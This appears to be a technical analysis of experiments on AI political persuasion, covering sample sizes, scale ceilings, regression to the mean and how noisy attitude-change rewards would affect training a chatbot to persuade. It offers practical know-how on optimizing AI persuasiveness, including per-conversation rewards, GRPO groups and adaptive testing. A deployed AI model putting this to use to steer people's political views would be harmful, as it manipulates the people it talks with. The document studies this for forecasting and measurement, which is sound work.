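The British values of σ, 28 without a pre-measure and 15 with one, fall within the ranges found in the same data. Converted to a 0–100 scale, the residual standard deviations in the between-groups experiments ran from 25 to 30 points without a pre-measure and from 13 to 21 with one.

Much of the spread in the second range comes from who was answering. With a pre-measure, the figures were 13 to 16 on Prolific but 18 to 21 on Lucid, where people failed many more of the researchers' attention checks. Even after people who failed at least two checks were removed, a comparison on Lucid would take about twice as many respondents as on Prolific (own arithmetic), so a panel that charges less per respondent can easily cost more per comparison.

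### More questions per respondent

Asking several questions about the same policy also reduces noise. One slider answer reflects a person's attitude plus some random error, such as an odd reading of the wording or a careless click. Averaging three answers cancels out some of this error. Hackenburg and colleagues used three items, so their σ of 15 already includes this benefit, and a survey with a single question may have a higher σ.

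A pre-measure and a multi-item scale help each other. Suppose that 70% of the variance in a single answer reflects a stable attitude and 30% is accident, and that the message moves everyone equally (a simplified example with invented shares). Starting from a standard deviation of 28, a 3-point difference would then need the following samples:

| Design | Variance that remains | Respondents per group |
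|---|---|---|
| One question, asked once | 100% | 1,370 |
| Three questions, asked once | 80% | 1,090 |
| One question, asked before and after | 51% | 700 |
| Three questions, asked before and after | 19% | 260 |

In the last row, 19% of the variance remains, less than half the 41% that would remain if the two savings simply multiplied. The extra saving arises because averaging three items also makes the pre-measure a much less noisy guide to the person's attitude than a single question. In real conversations, more than 19% will remain, because people react differently to the same argument, and asking more questions beforehand does not remove that variation.

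Broockman and colleagues found the same kind of interaction on a much larger scale in experiments that send canvassers to people's homes and survey the residents later. The traditional design is very inefficient. Canvassers might reach only 20% of the people they try, so an effect of 5 percentage points among those who open the door shrinks to 1 point across the whole group, and the study needs 80,000 survey responses instead of 3,200. If only one person in ten then answers the telephone survey, the canvassers have to try 400,000 homes to get 40,000 responses from those homes.

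The researchers considered four remedies:

- recruiting people from a known list, such as registered voters, and surveying them online
- asking about their attitudes before the visit
- combining several questions into one index
- visiting the control group too, with an unrelated message

The unrelated visit lets researchers identify who in the control group would have opened the door and leave out everyone else. The chats about dogs in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments serve a similar purpose.

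The four remedies can be used or left out in sixteen combinations. Broockman and colleagues calculated what each design would cost to reach the same precision, a standard error of 0.045 standard deviations. The study would cost over $1,000,000 with none of the remedies, not counting fixed costs, and about $20,000 with all four. A remedy used alone often saves little or nothing, and most of the benefit appears only when researchers combine at least two.

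That precision would detect an effect of about 3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 (own arithmetic). The dollar figures are worked examples for American canvassing. A paid chatbot study can't save nearly as much, because nearly everyone assigned to a chatbot talks with it, and nearly everyone who does answers the questions afterwards. A developer who already uses a pre-measure and a three-item scale has most of the available savings, so forecasts should not assume that better survey design will make the signal dozens of times cheaper.

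### Groups of different sizes

The formula assumes equal groups, which are the most efficient choice when both groups have the same variance and the same cost per respondent. For the same precision, a 60/40 split takes only 4% more people than an even one, a two-to-one split takes 12.5% more, and an 80/20 split takes 56% more. A 90/10 split takes almost three times as many people as an even one (own arithmetic). Adding respondents to the larger group soon stops helping, because most of the error comes from the smaller one.

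In Hackenburg and colleagues' third experiment, about 930 people read a message written by GPT-4.5 and about 2,630 talked with the same model. An even split would have given the same precision with about 2,740 people instead of 3,560 (own arithmetic). The researchers had a good reason for the uneven split, since they also needed the people who talked with GPT-4.5 for other comparisons.

Unequal groups can be the better choice when one condition is cheaper. If a nine-minute conversation costs four times as much as reading a short text, the cheapest design puts twice as many people in the reading group. Unequal groups can also be better when several comparisons share a control group. With nine versions, the control group should be about three times the size of each of the others (own arithmetic).

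The control group may also be less noisy. The standard errors in the third experiment imply a residual standard deviation of about 10 points among people who had a non-political chat, compared with 15 or 16 among those the AI tried to persuade (own arithmetic). This makes sense, because a persuasive conversation moves some people a lot and others not at all. If the control group's standard deviation is 10 rather than 15, testing one system against it takes about 28% fewer people than the first table suggests. This reduction doesn't apply to comparisons between two persuasive versions, which are the comparisons required for optimization.

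### When extra questions drive people away

Every additional question gives respondents another chance to drop out. Jordan and colleagues warn that this risk is greatest for sensitive topics, where repeated questions may upset people. They consider it reasonable to ask about those topics only once.

For ordinary political issues, a pre-measure is well worth including on statistical grounds. If it gives the same power with 56% of the respondents, it increases power overall as long as fewer than 44% of the people recruited quit because of it. People who quit during the pre-measure have not yet been assigned to a group, so their leaving can't bias the comparison between versions, though it may make the sample less representative.

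Departures after assignment are more dangerous. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, 10.6% of the people assigned to the smallest model gave no final answer, compared with 3.1% of the control group. In the second experiment's test of commercial models, 4.1% of the group with a reward model were missing, compared with 2.8% of the group without one. Suppose the conversation had annoyed the additional 1.3%, and they would have ended 20 points below everyone else. Their absence would make the reward model look about 0.26 points better than it was (own arithmetic with an invented gap). That error is negligible next to an effect of 10 points, but it is about a third of the 0.80 points that the researchers later found.

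A pre-measure also helps here. Researchers can check whether the people who stayed in each group started with similar attitudes, and they can fill in missing answers with people's first ones, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. Filling in the answers moved the second experiment's estimate from −0.08 to −0.17 and the third's from 0.80 to 0.74. Broockman and colleagues point out that lopsided dropout is hard to notice without a pre-measure or something else that predicts the answers well.

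### Why a small pilot is a bad guide

A small pilot is the obvious way to estimate σ and δ, and it works tolerably for σ. With 50 respondents, the true variance will usually lie between 30% below and 55% above the pilot's estimate, and the calculated sample size will be off by the same proportion (own arithmetic, assuming a bell curve). A planner can allow for an error of that size.

A pilot is nearly useless for estimating δ. Suppose the true difference between two versions is 1 point and the developer tries each version on 50 people. The standard error is 3 points, so the estimate could easily fall anywhere from −5 to 7. If the developer goes ahead only when the pilot result is statistically significant, the estimate must be at least 5.9 points in either direction, about six times the true size. If the pilot shows 6, the formula recommends 98 people per group, and a study of that size has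 about an 8% chance of detecting the real 1-point difference (own arithmetic).

A pilot that underestimates the effect can make the required sample look too large, even if the pilot itself is big. The formula gives about 550,000 people per group for the second experiment's estimate of the reward model's effect, −0.08, but about 5,500 for the third experiment's estimate, 0.80.

The same exaggeration appears when a developer tests many versions and reports the best. If eight versions are equally persuasive and 390 people try each, the highest score will on average be about 1.1 points too high through luck alone (own arithmetic, σ = 15). Testing the winner again on new respondents would remove the exaggeration, but it would take another 390 conversations.

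It is better to take σ from published studies of similar respondents and to set δ to the smallest improvement worth paying for. A campaign that would switch chatbots for a gain of 2 points needs 880 people per group, whatever a pilot showed. A developer who hopes to build up a large gain from many small ones has to detect much smaller differences, and so needs larger samples.

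## Ceilings, floors and coarse attitude scales

The sample sizes so far are based on the assumption that a message that shifts people's attitudes by 10 points also shifts their answers by 10 points. The recorded change can be smaller when the scale has a maximum and a minimum.

Suppose three people start at 40, 70 and 95 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a message would move each of them up by 10 points if the scale had no limit. The first two go to 50 and 80, but the third stops at 100. The recorded changes are 10, 10 and 5, so the average is 8.3 instead of 10. Researchers call this a ceiling effect, and they call the same problem at 0 a floor effect.

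The third person's answer can lose information even though 100 is supposed to mean complete agreement, because two people who both choose 100 can differ in how sure they are and in what it would take to change their minds.

### What the limit does to a reward

The table shows what happens to the same three people as the message gets stronger (own arithmetic).

| Movement without a limit | Recorded change from 40 | From 70 | From 95 | Average |
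|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 15.0 |
| 40 | 40 | 30 | 5 | 25.0 |
| 60 | 60 | 30 | 5 | 31.7 |
| 80 | 60 | 30 | 5 | 31.7 |

A reward based on measured attitude change depends partly on who takes the survey. A brilliant conversation can raise the rating of someone who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale by at most 5 points, so it can easily earn less reward than a mediocre conversation with someone who starts at 40.

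The reward also grows more slowly as the system gets better. An improvement from 40 to 60 points raises the average by only 6.7. If the reward levels off during training because people have reached the end of the scale, this could be mistaken for a limit to their persuadability, which Hackenburg and colleagues mention as a possible constraint on future systems.

In the last two rows, the stronger and weaker messages get the same reward, so training on that reward does not favor the stronger one.

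The floor of an attitude scale can hide failures. If a rude chatbot annoys someone who already answered 0, her answer can't fall further, so the conversation scores 0 instead of a negative number. A system that argued mostly with firm opponents would lose little reward for offending them.

Ceilings and floors matter more on issues where average opinion is already near one end of the scale. Suppose attitudes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, and the scale cuts off everything below 0 and above 100. If the curve is centred on 50, a message that raises attitudes by 10 points produces a recorded change of about 9.5 points. If it is centred on 75, the recorded change is about 7.9. A 1-point difference between two versions of the message then shrinks to about 0.7 points, and detecting it could take nearly twice as many respondents (own arithmetic, assuming the same residual spread).

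### Why initial opponents move further

Hackenburg and colleagues chose moderately popular issues for their first round to avoid ceiling effects. They did not filter the 697 later statements this way, so some respondents must have started close to the top of the scale.

Across the experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points, but it was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the statement. If half of the respondents initially disagreed, the average effect among the other half was only 3.6 points, by our calculation.

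In the most persuasive conditions, the effect was 15.9 points overall and about 26 among initial opponents. The gap grew from about 6 points to about 10, but opponents still moved about 1.6 times as far as the average respondent. Hackenburg and colleagues give the opponents' figure as 26.1 in the published paper and 26.5 in the preprint. In both versions they describe it as 74.3% above 15.2, which fits only 26.5, so either the 26.1 or the percentage is probably a mistake, though the difference doesn't matter for planning.

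Opponents have more room to move up the scale, which could fully explain why the effects are larger among them. If opponents start at 25 on average and the full sample starts at 50 (assumed figures), the two average effects are 20% and 19% of the distance to the top. These similar percentages fit that explanation, but at least two others would also produce larger effects among opponents.

One possible explanation is that opponents hear more that is new to them. Someone who already supports a policy has probably heard the main arguments for it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI systems persuaded largely by supplying information, and cite research in which new information moved people by similar amounts whatever they had believed before. If that is right, opponents aren't unusually open to information, but more of what they heard may have been new to them.

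The other explanation is that opponents are different people discussing different issues. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, but they could not assign anyone to be an opponent. Unpopular statements have more opponents, so conversations with opponents are disproportionately about unpopular statements. People may have thought less about some of those issues and so change their minds more easily.

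An analyst could check how much the ceiling contributes by comparing people who started at 40 with those who started at 60, because the ceiling can only affect people who might reach it. If the effect is already much smaller at 60, most of the decline must have another cause.

### Regression to the mean

Recruiting only opponents gives larger effects, which take fewer respondents to detect. With an effect of 15.2 instead of 9.4, a test against a control group would need about 38% as many respondents, if the spread of answers stayed the same (own arithmetic). But recruiting only opponents also makes a before–after reward misleading.

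Someone who usually answers around 55 might be careless with the slider on the day of the survey and land on 45, so the developer counts her as an opponent and recruits her. When she later answers 55 as usual, the developer credits the chatbot with a 10-point change it didn't cause. The opposite error, by someone who usually answers 45 but lands on 55, would have balanced this one, but the developer never recruits that person.

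Because of regression to the mean, people chosen for their extreme answers tend to give less extreme answers the next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them.

In the British experiments, the effect should be fairly small. The control group's residual standard deviation of about 10 points suggests a correlation of 0.92 between first and final answers. If first answers follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 25, people who start below 50 would rise by about 1.7 points without any persuasion, and those who start below 25 by about 3.2. If the survey used a single, less reliable question with a correlation of 0.7, the increases would be about 6 and 11 points (own arithmetic).

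A randomized control group removes this error. If the developer recruits only opponents and randomly assigns some of them to a chat about dogs, both groups contain the same share of people who answered too low by accident, so both drift upwards by the same amount on average. Subtracting the control group's change from the other group's leaves the effect of the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues measured effects against a control group, so regression to the mean shouldn't account for their 15.2 points.

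A raw before–after reward does not remove the drift. The drift cancels when a developer compares two randomly assigned versions, but it still distorts individual rewards. In Hackenburg and colleagues' second experiment, each extra point on the pre-measure was associated with only 0.79 extra points at the end. Someone who started at 20 gained about 12.6 points more, on average, than someone who started at 80 (own arithmetic). That difference is larger than the average effect of any commercial model they tested, and it combines regression to the mean, the ceiling and real differences in how persuadable people are. A developer who selected the conversations with the largest raw changes would mostly select people with low first answers.

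Regression to the mean causes more bias when the chatbot argues against each person's own view. If it argues for the same side with everyone, low answers drift up and high answers drift down, so the average barely changes. If it argues for the position with opponents and against it with supporters, both groups drift in the direction it argued. Without a control group, even a chatbot that had no effect would then appear to persuade everyone a little.

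### Five answers instead of 101

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used this two-way design with a control group. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people from Prolific, on raising the American minimum wage to $15 an hour and on letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

In the first experiment, the chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. Most of the 6,157 participants in the second experiment talked with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or xAI's Grok 4, while 1,224 watched an unrelated video. Across both issues and both directions, Claude had the largest average effect at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8).

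The opening question in the second experiment did not allow a neutral answer, so everyone had to be a supporter or an opponent, and the chatbot took the other side. This is a good way to avoid ceilings because each person has at least half the scale to cross. But it also means that opponents hear only arguments for the policy and supporters hear only arguments against it, so the two directions involve different people. The models had larger effects when they argued for a policy than when they argued against it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models might argue better for the Democratic position or that conservatives might be easier to persuade. They add that the gap could also come from the kind of people who join Prolific or from the choice of issues.

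The final question had five possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so each step is worth 25 points on a 0–100 scale. A person whose attitude has risen by 10 points can't report that change precisely. If people choose the nearest answer, about 40% of those who rose by 10 points go up a step and the other 60% give the same answer as before.

The rounding does little harm to an average over many people, since 40% of 25 is still 10. The noise it adds raises the required sample by about 23% if the residual standard deviation is otherwise 15 (own arithmetic). It distorts individual rewards more, since ten equally good conversations would produce roughly four rewards of 25 and six of 0.

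#### Scoring only yes or no

Chen and colleagues reported each result both as an average over the five answers and as the share of people on one side. The share is easier to explain, and it may be the better measure when only the side matters, as in a referendum. But it doesn't count movement within a side, such as a full step from "strongly agree" to "agree".

The two scores give noticeably different pictures of the minimum wage conversations:

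| Model | Argued for the increase: percentage points | Same: steps on the five-point scale | Argued against it: percentage points | Same: steps on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.1 | 0.41 | 16.2 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 17.5 | 0.52 | 14.0 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.2 | 0.48 | 13.4 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4 | 13.3 | 0.32 | 10.2 | 0.56 |

When the models argued for the increase, Claude came first on the yes/no score and third on the five-point scale. The standard errors are about 4 percentage points on the yes/no score and 0.10 steps on the five-point scale, so this difference in ranking could easily be chance. But an optimizer selecting a winner from these data would select a different model depending on the score.

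The direction of the gap also depends on the scale. All four models did better arguing for the increase on the yes/no score, in line with the paper's general finding, but better arguing against it on the five-point scale. For Claude, the five-point gap is about 2.6 standard errors, while the yes/no gap is less than one (own arithmetic). Perhaps many supporters began at "strongly agree" and moved a long way without switching sides, while opponents began closer to the boundary between yes and no. For tuition, arguing for the policy had the larger effect on both scores.

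Yes/no scoring can also reduce precision. Measuring the minimum wage effects equally well with it would take 1.7 to 2 times as many respondents, judging by the ratio of each estimate to its standard error. For tuition, the two scores were about equally precise (own arithmetic). The loss of precision depends on how many people start near the cutoff between yes and no, so a general formula can't give its size.

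The choice of score also affects how well a prompt appears to work. Chen and colleagues tested the facts-and-evidence instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, and found no overall advantage over a plain request to persuade. For tuition in the second experiment, the yes/no effect was 15.8 percentage points with the instructions and 18.4 without them. On the five-point scale, the effects were 0.536 and 0.533 steps. A developer who rewarded yes/no answers might have dropped the instructions, even though they made almost no difference on the five-point scale.

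The average also hides large differences between models. On the yes/no score, pooled over issues and directions, the instructions raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but lowered GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. The scoring is unlikely to explain a drop that large, and GPT-5 also did worse with the instructions on the five-point scale in most comparisons.

### What the remedies distort

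Adjusting for the pre-measure also removes much of the advantage of talking with people who start low, because the developer rewards only the difference between each person's final answer and the predicted one. Suppose the average respondent goes from 50 to 60, and each extra point at the start adds 0.79 points to the predicted final answer. People who start at 40, 70 and 95 are then predicted to end at about 52, 76 and 96. If they end at 50, 80 and 100, their rewards are about −2, 4 and 4 (own arithmetic).

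The adjustment removes the bonus for low starters and most of the regression to the mean, which the prediction already includes. But the ceiling remains, so the person at 95 can't score above 4 however good the conversation was, while the person at 40 could score up to 48. A straight line may also predict badly near the ends of the scale, where a curve would fit better. And because the adjustment compares each conversation with the average one, it can't show whether the system persuades at all.

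A developer could divide each change by the distance from the starting score to 100, instead of counting points. The three people who moved by 10, 10 and 5 points then score 17%, 33% and 100%, so the highest reward goes to the conversation with the person who already agreed almost completely.

This score is also very sensitive to small slider errors. A one-point error changes the score by 1.7 percentage points for someone who starts at 40 and by 20 for someone who starts at 95. If the person who starts at 95 drops to 85, the score is −200%, and for anyone who starts at 100 it is undefined. Dividing a group's total change by its total room is safer, and gives 25 out of 95, or 26%. That works for comparing two versions, but it doesn't provide a separate reward for each conversation.

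The average of several items can still rise after one item has reached the top of its scale. For example, someone may answer 100 when asked whether she supports a policy but only 80 when asked whether it would have good consequences. Averaging makes the scale less coarse too, since three five-point questions give 13 possible values about 8 points apart on a 0–100 scale, while one question gives five values 25 points apart. It also makes the measure more reliable, which reduces regression to the mean.

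These benefits depend on the questions differing enough that people don't answer 100 to all of them. But the more they differ, the harder it is to say what the average measures. A chatbot could raise it by convincing people that a policy would work without changing their support for it. Reversing one item, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, also helps with people who tend to agree with any statement.

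**Choosing mid-scale issues** is the most direct way to keep people away from the limits of the scale, and it requires no special scoring. The main drawback is that the results describe only contested issues. A system trained on them might do worse on a policy that most people already support or reject, and the reward would not show it. The noise may also be greater, as it was in the first round of the British experiments.

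Respondents can also hold extreme attitudes when the average is moderate. If half the population answers 0 and the other half answers 100, the average is 50, but every supporter is already at the ceiling. A developer has to look at the distribution of individual answers to find out how much room they have to move.

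## What respondent noise does to a training update

Many small training updates can add up to progress even when each one relies on poor information, because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose each update moves a model 1 unit in the right direction and also adds a random error of about 10 units. Progress grows in proportion to the number of updates, but the accumulated error typically grows only with its square root. After 100 updates, the progress and the error are both about 100 units. After 10,000 updates, the progress is 10,000 units and the error about 1,000 (own arithmetic).

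This works only if the errors are unbiased. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves this for REINFORCE, a training method that makes a model's choices more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. If the noise averages zero, the estimated step is correct on average, and the extra scatter shrinks as the number of conversations grows. More conversations do not remove a bias in the reward. For example, if respondents overstate their agreement after a friendly chat, the system learns to be friendly, however many people it talks with.

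*ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to rewards because scores with only a few possible values can give the training procedure almost no signal to learn from. Attitude rewards already vary so much that added noise is unnecessary, and the main question is how many conversations it takes to average the existing noise away.

### How much of one reward is signal

Some conversations would persuade better than others if many people could have them. The standard deviation of these true averages is τ (tau), and σ is again the residual standard deviation of about 15 points. The reliability of a single reward is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between conversations:

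reliability = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

If τ is 2 points, the reliability is 4 ÷ 229, or 1.7%. The rest of the variance in scores reflects who the respondent was and how she happened to answer. If a conversation scores 30 points above the average, the best estimate of its real advantage is about 0.5 points (own arithmetic, as is the table).

| True spread between conversations (τ) | Reliability of one reward | Conversations worth one noise-free conversation | What a batch of 64 is worth |
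|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.4% | 226 | 0.3 noise-free conversations |
| 2 points | 1.7% | 57 | 1.1 |
| 5 points | 10% | 10 | 6.4 |

τ matters a great deal, and its value of 2 is an assumption. A rough check uses the 500 conversations, out of about 70,000, that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted to be the most persuasive. These had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. On a bell curve, the top 0.7% average about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the 6.5-point gap implies a standard deviation of about 2.3 points (own arithmetic).

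That figure covers different models, instructions and training methods. A developer who trains one model with one set of instructions will see less variety, so τ could easily be 1. Hackenburg and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their reward model helped commercial systems less than open ones. They suggest that commercial models may write more consistent replies, which leaves less to choose from. A τ of 5 seems too high for one model, since the best instructions improved GPT-4.5 by only 5.0 points over the others.

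The spread, τ, is also likely to shrink during training. As a model settles on the style that earns the most reward, its conversations become more alike, but the respondents stay just as varied. If τ falls from 2 to 1, the developer needs about four times as many conversations to get the same information.

### How often a pair of respondents picks the better message

A developer could instead record only which of two messages changed attitudes more. Standard reward models learn from labels of this kind. With one respondent per message, the difference between the two rewards has a standard deviation of 15 × √2, or about 21 points, so a message that is truly 2 points more persuasive wins only 54% of the time.

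| True difference | Correct with one respondent per message | Respondents per message for 75% accuracy | For 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 52% | 205 | 740 |
| 2 points | 54% | 52 | 185 |
| 5 points | 59% | 9 | 30 |

These figures (own arithmetic, σ = 15) assume that the developer averages the attitude changes for each message before comparing them. Counting which message wins in each pair of respondents is less efficient, because a win by 1 point counts as much as a win by 40. For a 2-point difference, a majority vote needs about 80 pairs to reach 75% accuracy, while averaging needs 52 respondents per message.

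Even so, a label that is right 54% of the time still moves the model in the right direction on average. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied training with a checking program that makes mistakes. They subtract the share of bad answers that the checker accepts from the share of good answers that it accepts. Their theory predicts that if the difference is above zero, the model ends up as good as it would have with a perfect checker but takes longer to get there, and if the difference is below zero, the model gets steadily worse. When they corrupted the rewards of a small model learning to write Python code, its accuracy began to fall at about the point the theory predicted.

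For the 54% label, the result is roughly 0.54 − 0.46, or 0.08. In their model, when half the answers are good, the average step is then about 13 times smaller than with a perfect checker (own arithmetic). The slowdown grows as training continues. Late in training, doubling the number of updates cuts the remaining bad answers to a quarter with a perfect checker, but only to half with a checker that also rejects some good answers.

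The theory describes the model's average movement but omits the random scatter around it. With labels this weak, that scatter is the main practical problem, so "later" could mean after any developer's budget has run out.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) concludes instead that corrupted rewards lead to a strictly worse model. The two results may rest on different assumptions. For example, many training procedures penalize a model for moving far from its starting point, and the penalty would then outweigh a weaker reward sooner. For a forecaster, the disagreement matters less than it seems, because a slower run on a fixed budget also ends with a worse model.

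### Where the factor of 57 comes from

A policy gradient is an estimate of how to change a model's weights to increase the average reward. In its simplest form, each conversation contributes

(R − b) × s

Here R is the reward, b is the average reward for similar respondents, and s describes how the weights would have to change to make the AI's side of that conversation more likely. The update makes the AI's side of a conversation more likely if the reward was above b, and less likely if it was below.

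The difference R − b has two parts: the conversation's real advantage, with a standard deviation of τ, and the noise from the respondent, with a standard deviation of σ. If the two are independent, their variances add. Averaging over K conversations then gives

variance of the estimated step ≈ S × (τ² + σ²) ÷ K

where S is the average of s². With a noise-free reward, the σ² would disappear. To get the same variance with noise, K has to grow by a factor of (τ² + σ²) ÷ τ², which is 229 ÷ 4, or about 57. This is the inverse of the reliability.

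The calculation requires several assumptions:

- The noise averages zero for every conversation, whatever the AI wrote, and is equally large for all of them.
- The respondents are independent of one another.
- The developer knows the average reward b accurately.
- The size of s is unrelated to how good the conversation was, and the true step is small compared with the scatter around it.

The first assumption is the least safe, because the scale's floor and ceiling are enough to make both the mean and the spread of the error depend on the respondent's starting score. The σ of 15 also includes real differences between conversations, but if those have a standard deviation of 2 points, removing them only lowers σ to 14.9.

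*Learning to Present* (2026), on training a model to make slides, gives a rule of thumb that learning from rewards of this kind becomes unreliable when the noise exceeds the true spread between answers. Attitude rewards are far beyond that limit, with 15 points of noise and a true spread of 2. The rule applies to a small group of answers, though, and a large enough batch can make up for the noise. An update needs about 3,700 real conversations to match 64 noise-free ones, so 1,000 such updates need about 3.7 million (own arithmetic).

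#### Why the total could be much smaller

Training may not need updates that precise. The total number of conversations needed depends on how many separate things the model has to learn, because one conversation can provide information about many of them.

Suppose ten features of an AI's style each add 1 point of persuasion, and each appears at random in half of the conversations. After 640 conversations, comparing those with and without a given feature would correctly show that it helps 80% of the time, and the same conversations can be used to test all ten features. Keeping the features that looked helpful would increase persuasion by about 3 points on average. If the same 10 points came from 100 features worth 0.1 points each, the gain from 640 conversations would be only about 0.3 points, and reaching 80% accuracy on each feature would take 64,000 conversations (own arithmetic, assuming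 that the features work independently).

Real features aren't labelled, and a training procedure that adjusts billions of weights will be less efficient than this comparison. But some evidence suggests that a few features matter most. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of checkable claims in a conversation explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across their experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models. A developer might therefore get a large early gain from thousands of conversations and then need far more for each further improvement.

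#### More messages or more respondents per message

With 4,000 respondents, a developer who trains on written messages could show 4,000 messages to one person each or 80 messages to 50 people each. Averaging over 50 people makes each reward much more reliable, but it makes the update noisier because the developer tries far fewer messages. At a τ of 2, the update's variance nearly doubles (own arithmetic).

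In a general analysis of this choice, Timor and colleagues find that the best option for reducing noise is the one with the lowest product of cost per reward and noise variance. Doubling the number of respondents per message doubles the cost and halves the noise variance, so the product stays the same. Spreading the respondents over more messages is then better because it adds variety. Extra survey questions, however, can reduce the noise by a larger proportion than they raise the cost.

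### Why each alternative needs a new person

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. As Rad and colleagues describe it, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers to a hard question all tend to score low, and subtracting the average removes that disadvantage.

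With attitude rewards, a group of eight conversations needs eight people, because a person can hear a case for the first time only once. The developer can give all eight the same issue and choose people with the same pre-measure, but the 15 points of noise would remain, because that figure is already adjusted for the pre-measure. The conversations also diverge once the respondents write their first replies, because the AI is then answering different points.

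The average of a group of eight is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 5.3 points, more than twice the assumed spread between conversations. Comparing each conversation with the average of the other seven takes about 14% more conversations than comparing it with a precisely known average (own arithmetic). A developer with records from thousands of earlier respondents can avoid most of this increase by predicting the average from the issue and the pre-measure.

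Dividing by the group's standard deviation also shrinks the signal. A conversation 2 points better than average would score 1 if the rewards were noise-free and τ were 2. With respondent noise, the group's standard deviation is about 15, so the same advantage adds only 0.13 to the score (own arithmetic). The developer could compensate by taking larger steps, but that would enlarge the random errors by the same factor.

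People can return to discuss a different issue, as many did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and a list of 697 issues allows for many more conversations with each person. But the researchers told participants at the end that the study was about whether AI could persuade them. People who know this may be more guarded next time, and an argument about fuel taxes may already have changed their views on net zero.

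Each person also provides only one reward for a conversation that averages seven turns. In an email discussion of Hackenburg and colleagues' paper, Thomas Costello, who has studied how conversations with AI weaken conspiracy beliefs, hoped for a record of attitudes after every turn, but the researchers had not collected one. If seven replies contributed equally and independently to a spread of 2 points, the reward's reliability as a measure of any one reply would be about 0.25% (own arithmetic). Asking people for their attitude after every turn would show when it changed, but would also interrupt the conversation and remind them that someone is measuring them.

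### Why the best-looking message is usually overrated

The more messages a developer tests, the more luck inflates the winner's score. Suppose 20 messages are equally persuasive and 200 people read each one, for 4,000 responses in total. With a standard deviation of 15 points, each message's average has a standard error of 15 ÷ √200, or 1.06 points. The highest of 20 such averages will typically be 1.87 standard errors above the true mean, so the winner will look about 2 points better than the rest even though it is no more persuasive (own arithmetic).

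If the messages really differ, choosing the winner helps, but less than it appears to. With a τ of 1, the winner of the same test has a measured advantage of about 2.7 points over the average message and a true advantage of about 1.3. With a τ of 2, the measured advantage is 4.2 points and the true advantage is 3.3 (own arithmetic).

Political campaigns face the same problem when they test their ads. Hewitt and colleagues' archive contains 617 ads from 146 experiments with over 500,000 respondents, or about four ads per experiment and 800 respondents per ad. If the British σ of 15 applied to them, the top-scoring of four equally effective ads would land about 0.5 points above average by chance (own arithmetic), which is a large error when the ads' effects are small. Campaigns still have good reason to test, since it is hard to predict which ads will persuade, as the Berkman Klein Center's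 *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024) notes in its summary of the study.

Selecting individual conversations is much less reliable than selecting messages that 200 people have read. At a reliability of 1.7%, the top quarter of conversations score about 19 points above average, but their real advantage is about 0.3 points (own arithmetic). Hackenburg and colleagues' models that imitated such conversations gained 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

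Costello raised the related concern that selecting successful conversations may partly select people who were ready to change their minds. In a policy-gradient update, such differences between people waste data but shouldn't cause bias, because the update credits only the AI's replies, given what the person had written so far, and those replies are sampled at random. But a developer who looks for patterns in the successful conversations could be misled. If persuadable people ask more questions, for example, encouraging questions could look effective even if it has no effect.

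#### Testing the winner again

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) included a group of human persuaders who had been the top performers in a separate persuasion tournament. Their 7.2-point effect was measured in later experiments on new respondents, so it isn't exaggerated by any luck that may have helped them win the tournament.

A second test gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's effect, but it can't show that the winner was the best choice, because a better message may have scored low by chance in the first round and been dropped. Confirming a small lead also takes a large sample. If the winner is really 1.3 points better than a typical message, showing this with 80% power takes about 2,100 people per group, which is more in total than the original test of all 20 messages (own arithmetic). And if a developer retests five finalists and reports the highest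 score, that score will again tend to be exaggerated, though by less.

### Sending more people to the promising versions

A developer can assign more respondents to some versions than to others. Adaptive experiments recruit people in waves and use the results of each wave to decide how to assign versions in the next. *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification* (2021) describes an adaptive design by the economists Kasy and Sautmann that uses a new random sample for each wave and is meant to find the best option rather than measure them all precisely.

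The older approach is Thompson sampling, which assigns people to each option in proportion to the probability that it is the best (*Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance*, 2020). If the probabilities for three chatbots after the first wave are 80%, 15% and 5%, Thompson sampling sends 80% of the next wave to the leader. That is sensible if the aim is to persuade as many people as possible during the experiment, but it leaves few people to check whether the second chatbot is worse. Kasy and Sautmann's exploration sampling multiplies each probability by one minus itself and rescales the results into shares, so the leader never gets more than half the people. In this example, the shares are 48%, 38% and 14% (own arithmetic).

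Adaptive assignment helps most when some versions are clearly bad, because the developer can stop assigning respondents to them. It helps much less when the versions are close together. With 50 people per version in the first wave, each average has a standard error of 2.1 points, so versions that differ by 1 point will still look nearly equal and get nearly equal shares of later respondents. Several waves also take longer than one, and the news may change between them. A version that got most of its respondents after a popular budget could look better just because of the timing, unless the developer compares versions only within the same wave. Simple averages from adaptive experiments can also be misleading, because a version that does badly by chance at first gets few new respondents, so its average may stay too low.

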